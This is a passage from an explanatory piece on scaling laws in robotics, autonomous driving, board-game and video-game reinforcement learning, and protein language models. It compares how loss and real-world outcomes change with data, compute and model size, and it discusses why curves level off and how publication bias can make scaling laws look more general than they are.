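No study so far has tested a forecast of real-world success on a much larger robot dataset. *Physical AI* describes most of what such a test requires. Researchers would keep the training method fixed and change the amount and variety of the data separately. They would count new recordings apart from repeated passes over old ones, test every network under the same unfamiliar conditions, and use small runs to predict the result of a large one before looking at it.

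Studies of scaling in robotics should measure success at the task and run enough trials to support their claims. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Lin and colleagues ran 40 trials for each of their new tasks.

Two further comparisons would separate the main explanations. One is to train the same network on the same demonstrations with and without touch sensors. If success levels off without touch and keeps rising with it, Brooks is right that touch data is missing. The other is to keep the robot data fixed and start from vision-language models of several sizes. A larger model might reduce the data needed by the same factor at every level of success. Or it might make the scaling curve steeper, so that the reduction grows as the robot improves. In that case, Goldberg's 100,000 years would be a poor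 guide to when general-purpose robots will arrive.

A first version of the test is feasible now. No one has yet tested the forecast that 1,191 environments would bring the mouse task to a score of 0.99. At 50 demonstrations per environment, the test would need about 60,000 recordings, 1.5 times as many as the original study collected. At the pace of the three people with handheld grippers, recording them would take about 500 hours of work, plus the time needed to find 1,191 desks.

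## Scaling laws in driving, games, biology and other domains

Roboticists have to pay for almost every demonstration they train on, but data are easier to get in some other domains. A company with a fleet of cars can record its drivers on every trip, a game-playing program can generate as many games as its developer can afford to run, and biologists have collected billions of protein sequences. Researchers have found smooth scaling curves in all three, but the curves don't always measure what people want from the model.

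### Predicting traffic

A self-driving car has to predict what the people around it will do before it can choose a path. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how this ability scales at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. The models receive a map, the state of the traffic lights and the last five seconds of movement around the car, then predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. They choose each movement from a fixed list of small displacements, so they predict "motion tokens" much as a language model predicts words, with the same cross-entropy loss.

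The team had 447,000 hours (about 51 years) of driving by human safety drivers. They trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, at seven levels of compute spanning more than two orders of magnitude.

The loss of Waymo's models fell as a power law in compute, and the fit was much better when it included a floor, a level below which the loss can't fall. Waymo doesn't know how much of that floor comes from true unpredictability in traffic. Some of it may come from the data, because many training examples overlapped and the models received only a simplified description of each scene.

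The best model size grew as C^0.63, where C is compute, and the best number of examples as C^0.44. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. Chinchilla's size exponent for language is lower, at about 0.5. The difference may not be real, because Baniodeh and colleagues used the same batch size, warm-up and peak learning rate for every model, and similar choices inflated Kaplan's exponent for language.

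At the same compute, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model, a difference too large to dismiss easily. The team suggests that driving takes less stored knowledge than language, and that a model needs a lot of data to encounter rare events because most driving is straight ahead.

To test whether models with lower loss drove better, the team briefly retrained each one to follow a given route, then ran it in 30-second simulated scenes. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Because a car can avoid collisions by hardly moving, the team first adjusted the models to be about equally assertive.

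The number of failures fell as pretraining compute grew, along a curve much like the one for loss. This is good evidence that scale improved the driving itself, because the models shared one design and one training method. But the measure counts harmless differences from the human driver as failures, and nobody tested these models on a road. Baniodeh and colleagues warn that their range of compute is too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance.

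Waymo's cars also record the drivers around them, which could be a cheap source of data. When the team trained models only on other road users, the models could still predict the movements of Waymo's own car. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful as 2 to 3 miles of recordings from the car itself. However, all the observed drivers were near a Waymo car, so footage from elsewhere may be less useful.

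### Better predictions without better driving

Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA got a less encouraging result in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025). Their network learns by imitating human drivers and turns camera images directly into a path for the next three seconds. They trained it on 16 hours of driving, then 32, and so on up to 8,192, and measured how far the end of the predicted path was from where the human driver ended up.

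This error followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.40 and a floor. With 8,192 hours of data, the average error was 0.91 metres. The fitted floor makes up about 93% of that, so further improvement would take a great deal of data.

| Further fall in error | Additional driving needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 hours |
| 3% | about 29,000 hours |
| 5% | about 273,000 hours |

These figures apply to one small network. A network with about 70% more parameters matched its best result with only about 3,000 hours.

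The forecasts were also too optimistic. Naumann and colleagues fitted their formula to datasets of up to 2,048 hours, then used it to estimate how much data the network would need to match the error it reached at 8,192 hours. The formula gave 4,793 hours. For turns, a slightly different formula gave only 2,789 hours.

The more serious problem appeared when the team put the networks in a simulator and measured how far they drove before leaving the road. The distance grew with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at about one kilometre, even though the prediction error kept falling over the next five doublings of the data. Larger networks and altered training images did not help either.

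Part of the explanation is that in imitation learning, a small mistake can lead to a situation no demonstration covers, a problem that also affects robot arms. Good drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so thousands more hours of their driving add few examples of how to get back.

Waymo's models also learned by imitation, so imitation can't fully explain why the two results differ. NVIDIA's network had to interpret simulated images after training on real ones, while Waymo's models received the positions of road users directly. NVIDIA also tested only two highway scenarios with little traffic. Its result shows that a lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better driving, but it doesn't show that driving generally stops improving at 256 hours.

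A driving score that improves with scale can also hide a weakness. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained simulated drivers on increasing numbers of recorded scenes. The drivers that learned by imitation improved along a curved power law and levelled off at about 20,000 scenes. Reinforcement learning produced drivers that had far fewer collisions and covered 99% of the distance to their goals.

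Jeon and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on each network's internal activity to predict where nearby vehicles would go next. With more training data, the networks became better at ignoring distant vehicles, but in near-collisions the correct prediction about the dangerous vehicle still appeared too late. The simulated drivers also did worse when the researchers removed other vehicles at random, which should have made driving easier. Near-collisions are rare, so a network can fail in many of them and still have an excellent average score.

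### Recognizing objects on the road

Waymo has also scaled up perception, the step that finds cars, cyclists and pedestrians in the sensor data. *STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained networks that combine laser, radar and camera data, using 25 million to 483 million parameters and 3.2 million to 51.2 million training examples.

Enlarging the network or the dataset always lowered the loss, but by less each time, and the points did not form the straight lines the researchers expected based on language models. They offer several explanations. They enlarged only the central transformer and left the parts that process each sensor's data unchanged. Another model had produced most of the labels, so its mistakes limited what the networks could learn. Driving data are also repetitive, even across different trips.

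A bend does not rule out a scaling law, because a power law with a high floor also bends. The study also found that enlarging the network helped most when the dataset was small. This is harder to fit into the usual two-term formula from language modelling, in which a larger network lowers the loss by the same amount however much data there is.

Waymo could still improve its system by making it larger, but it had no reliable formula for predicting the gain. After further training on human-labelled data, the best network set a record for detecting objects on the Waymo Open Dataset, a public test.

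### Board games

DeepMind's AlphaZero learns board games by playing against itself, so it generates its own training data, and its goal is to win. It uses a neural network to guide its search through possible moves. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero programs of many sizes to play Connect Four and Pentago and rated them with Elo, the rating system used in chess.

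Elo treats each player as having a strength γ. The chance that player A beats player B is

γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B)

and a player's rating is 400·log₁₀ γ plus a constant. If strength grows as a power of compute, so that γ is proportional to C^a, then

rating = 400·a·log₁₀ C + constant

A straight line on a chart of rating against the logarithm of compute therefore means that strength follows a power law in compute. If the exponent a were 0.5, ten times the compute would add 200 points, and the new player would beat the old one about 76% of the time. Earlier researchers saw such lines but did not always recognize them as power laws.

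Neumann and Gros found that playing strength followed a power law in both parameter count and compute. A follow-up, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), added Oware and checkers and found power laws in all four games, though some held over only part of the range. Sengupta and colleagues caution that there is still little evidence of these laws extending to more complex games such as chess and Go.

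The follow-up also suggests where the regularity comes from. If players choose at random among b possible moves at every turn, and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position, then there are b^d possible positions after d moves, and each occurs in a fraction b^(−d) of games. When all positions are ranked from most to least common, those reached after d moves have ranks of around b^d, so a position's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. This is Zipf's law, which word frequencies also follow. The rules of real games make the pattern smoother and slightly change its exponent.

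In board games, the branching of possible moves could therefore supply the power law in skill frequencies that the skills theory of scaling assumes.

### Why raw reward is uneven

Many tasks have no opponent, and their scores can rise very unevenly. In the video game StarPilot, a player gets one point for each enemy destroyed and ten more for reaching the end of the level. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that getting the first 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but going from there to 15 or 20 takes little more skill. The score therefore rises quickly at some levels of compute and barely moves at others. The game's designer chose how to award points, so the score has no reason to follow a power law.

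Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute any model in the family needs to reach the same score. Suppose the best models score 3 points with 1 unit of compute, 8 with 10 units, 18 with 100 and 20 with 1,000. An agent that scores 18 has an intrinsic performance of 100, and one that scores 20 has 1,000. Going from 18 to 20 counts as a tenfold improvement because it takes ten times as much compute.

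Among the best models, intrinsic performance equals compute by definition, so the measure can't show that reward is predictable. Its purpose is to reveal how performance depends on model size and on the amount of play. With N parameters and E steps of play, Hilton and colleagues found that intrinsic performance I approximately follows

I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^α + (E₀/E)^ε

where the other symbols are fitted constants. As with the Chinchilla formula, this means that the best model size grows as a power of compute. The exponent was between about 0.40 and 0.65 for three simple video games, and about 0.76 for a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2. The researchers don't trust the exact values, partly because they did not run separate training for each compute budget, and they consider it possible that careful measurement would give about 0.5 everywhere.

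The amount of training needed for a given model size varied far more. A model needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as an equally large one did on labelling handwritten digits. One reason may be that the result of a good move in Dota 2 can appear much later, mixed with the results of many other moves, so the model needs more examples to learn which move helped. Hilton and colleagues also trained models on a version of the digit task that credited each answer with the rewards for later answers as well as its own. Once they included enough later rewards, the training needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of rewards included. Cotra's forecast of transformative AI had assumed a similar relation.

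One game, CoinRun, did have a useful score that followed a power law. A player either reaches the coin or fails, and the ratio of failures to successes fell as compute grew, with an exponent of 0.40 in easy mode and 0.48 in hard mode. Ten times the compute therefore cut the ratio by about 60% and 67%, respectively. Reinforcement learning can follow a power law, but this depends on having a suitable measure of success.

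### A better score for forecasting

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) looked for a score that would let them forecast performance. They adapted Elo to single-player games. Two agents play the same 1,024 levels separately, and the agent with more points on a level wins that level.

They used StarPilot and Craftax, a survival game in which players fight enemies and explore dungeons. They fitted a straight line to the ratings of the best agents trained with 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, then trained agents with ten and a hundred times as much compute.

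| Game | Training compute | Predicted rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| StarPilot | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2,267 | 2,186 |

Each tenfold increase in compute should add about 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax, enough for the new agent to beat the old one on almost four out of five levels in both games. A similar forecast based on raw reward was much worse, and in Craftax a straight line did not fit even the smaller agents' rewards.

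Both forecasts for 10¹⁹ FLOP were about 80 points too high. In Craftax, among agents of the size the law prescribed, the rating rose by only about half the expected amount over the last tenfold increase in compute. The trend may be starting to bend, or the prescribed settings may have been less suitable at the larger scale.

The largest Craftax agent scored 54.0% on the benchmark, compared with a previous record of 20.6%. But it trained on 135 billion frames of play, while the earlier agent used 4 billion. Such an increase is practical only where a simulator can generate data very easily.

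Elo also doesn't measure the margin of victory. An agent that outscores its rival on every level wins every comparison, whether by one point or a thousand, so the rating predicts which agent is better but not how well either will do the job.

Craftax also showed that when agents learn from reward, more compute doesn't always favor a larger model. At 10¹⁴ FLOP a larger model beat a smaller one, at 3 × 10¹⁴ the smaller one won, and at 10¹⁵ the larger one was ahead again. The agents first learned to fight, then discovered that entering the dungeon brought more reward, and fought less as they learned to do that. Zheng and colleagues think the agents reused capacity they had needed for fighting, so extra size brought little benefit. The smaller model could also play more for the same compute. A language model has to predict the same wide range of text throughout training, so it can't drop a subject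 in this way. The researchers conclude that there may be no single scaling law for all reinforcement learning environments.

### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. A protein language model treats each amino acid as a token and learns to predict missing or upcoming ones, much like an ordinary language model.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, argued that developers had at first made these models larger without working out the best use of compute. They looked for a better balance using a dataset of 939 million protein sequences. Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, found that the best model size grows less than proportionally with compute and that the training loss reaches a plateau. Their 35-million-parameter model, trained in a single pass over a reduced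 dataset, reached a perplexity comparable to that of the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2. If the comparison is fair, having over 400 times as many parameters barely improved ESM-2's predictions.

Biologists usually want to predict something other than the next amino acid, such as whether a mutation will damage or improve a protein. To predict a mutation's effect, they compare the probability a model gives the mutated sequence with the probability it gives the original. They can check the predictions against ProteinGym, a collection of experiments that measured how well millions of mutated proteins work.

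Protein language models seem to predict the effects of mutations better as they grow, but only up to a certain size. *RITA* (2022) reported that its larger models made better predictions. Later tests included even larger models. *Efficient inference, training, and fine-tuning of protein language models* tested the ESM models on 94 human proteins and found that predictions improved up to 650 million parameters but not beyond that. A 2026 blog post by arogozhnikov summarizes a wider analysis by Pascal Notin, which found that performance in several families of models levels off after about a billion parameters and declines after five billion.

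*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) provides some evidence about the cause. It tested how well each layer of a model could predict the effects of mutations. In ESM-2 models with 650 million parameters or more, the middle layers did well and the later layers added little. In small models, predictions improved fairly steadily from layer to layer.

*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why a larger model can be worse at predicting the effects of mutations. A model predicts these effects well if its probabilities match the variation among related proteins, and for most proteins the match is best when the model gives the original sequence a moderate probability. Suppose a protein still works with a second amino acid at some position but not with a third. A moderately confident model might give the original 60%, the harmless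 alternative 30% and the harmful one 0.1%. A model that has nearly memorized the protein might give the original 99.9% and both alternatives almost nothing. It would have a lower loss on that protein, but its probabilities would make it much harder to tell the harmless mutation from the harmful one.

A lower loss can make a protein model less capable, whereas the usual worry in language is that it improves ability too little. According to Notin's analysis, even simple methods that combine a protein's three-dimensional structure with a comparison of related proteins do better than models with billions of parameters. Extra information matters more than extra size in this case, much as touch may matter more than video for a robot.

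Other results suggest that scale can help in biology. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* trained models on yearly versions of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. The models' predictions of protein function improved as the database grew, though not every year, and showed no sign of levelling off. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* used compute-optimal scaling laws to scale the ProGen3 models to 46 billion parameters, and reported that larger models can generate a broader range of proteins. Generating a plausible protein is closer to what these models are trained to do than ranking mutations of an existing one.

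Graph neural networks, which process networks such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, have a similar problem. Sengupta and colleagues report that these models' training loss improves with more data, but their performance on practical tasks often fluctuates unpredictably.

### The failures nobody publishes

The published record probably makes scaling laws look more general than they are, because teams are less likely to publish an erratic curve than a straight line over several orders of magnitude. Other developers can use the straight line, but a team with an erratic curve can't easily tell whether the domain doesn't scale or its own training was at fault.

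Nobody knows the actual publication rates, but publication bias could make scaling laws look much more common than they are. Suppose researchers study 100 domains and half of them follow a power law. If they publish 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures, 40 papers will report a power law and 10 will report none. A reader would conclude that scaling laws hold in 80% of domains, when the true figure is 50%.

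Researchers also select what to include in the studies they publish. Hilton and colleagues chose their three simple video games partly because the learning curves were less noisy than in similar games. Zheng and colleagues left the smallest compute budget out of some of their Craftax fits because the trend broke down there. Both teams disclosed these choices and had good reasons for them, but each choice makes the remaining curve look cleaner. The *STELLAR* study is a partial exception because it reported finding no clean law, though it also had a benchmark record to report.

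### Where scaling helps

The table compares the main results. "Range" means the span of scales at which the researchers tested models, including any larger runs they used to check a forecast.

| Domain | Quantity scaled | Range | Result | Did the useful outcome improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic prediction, Waymo | Compute | More than 100× | Loss follows a power law with a floor | Yes, fewer failures in simulation |
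| Driving from cameras, NVIDIA | Hours of driving | 16 to 8,192 | Error falls with an exponent of about 0.40 towards a high floor | Only up to 256 hours |
| Object detection, Waymo | Parameters and examples | 25 to 483 million; 3.2 to 51.2 million | Loss falls, but with no clean law | Yes, a benchmark record |
| Board games | Parameters and compute | Varies by game | Playing strength follows a power law over all or part of the range | Yes, strength is the goal |
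| StarPilot and Craftax | Compute | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ FLOP | Rating rises by 241 or 224 points per tenfold increase | Yes, but raw reward is hard to forecast |
| Protein mutations, ESM models | Parameters | 8 million to 15 billion | Little gain in loss from the largest sizes | Only up to about 650 million |

The success of scaling depends more on how close the training objective is to the goal than on how much data is available. AlphaZero trains to win, and its developers judge it by whether it wins. A protein model trains to predict which sequences exist, which is only loosely related to how well a mutated protein will work. Data was plentiful even in the failures. Protein databases are enormous, and the distance NVIDIA's cars could drive stopped increasing long before the company ran out of recordings.

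New data must also contain something the model still needs to learn. In a game, a stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never saw, so its data change as it improves. In NVIDIA's dataset, almost 92% of the driving was lane keeping, and more lane keeping could not teach a car to recover from a mistake.

The measure of success also has to change smoothly, or a developer can't forecast it even when the model is improving. Elo and the ratio of failures to successes change smoothly, but points in a video game often don't.

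A developer entering a new field can test for most of these problems at little expense by measuring both the loss and the outcome users care about at every scale. NVIDIA would have had its first warning from a simulator test of the network trained on 512 hours of data, a sixteenth of what the company eventually used.
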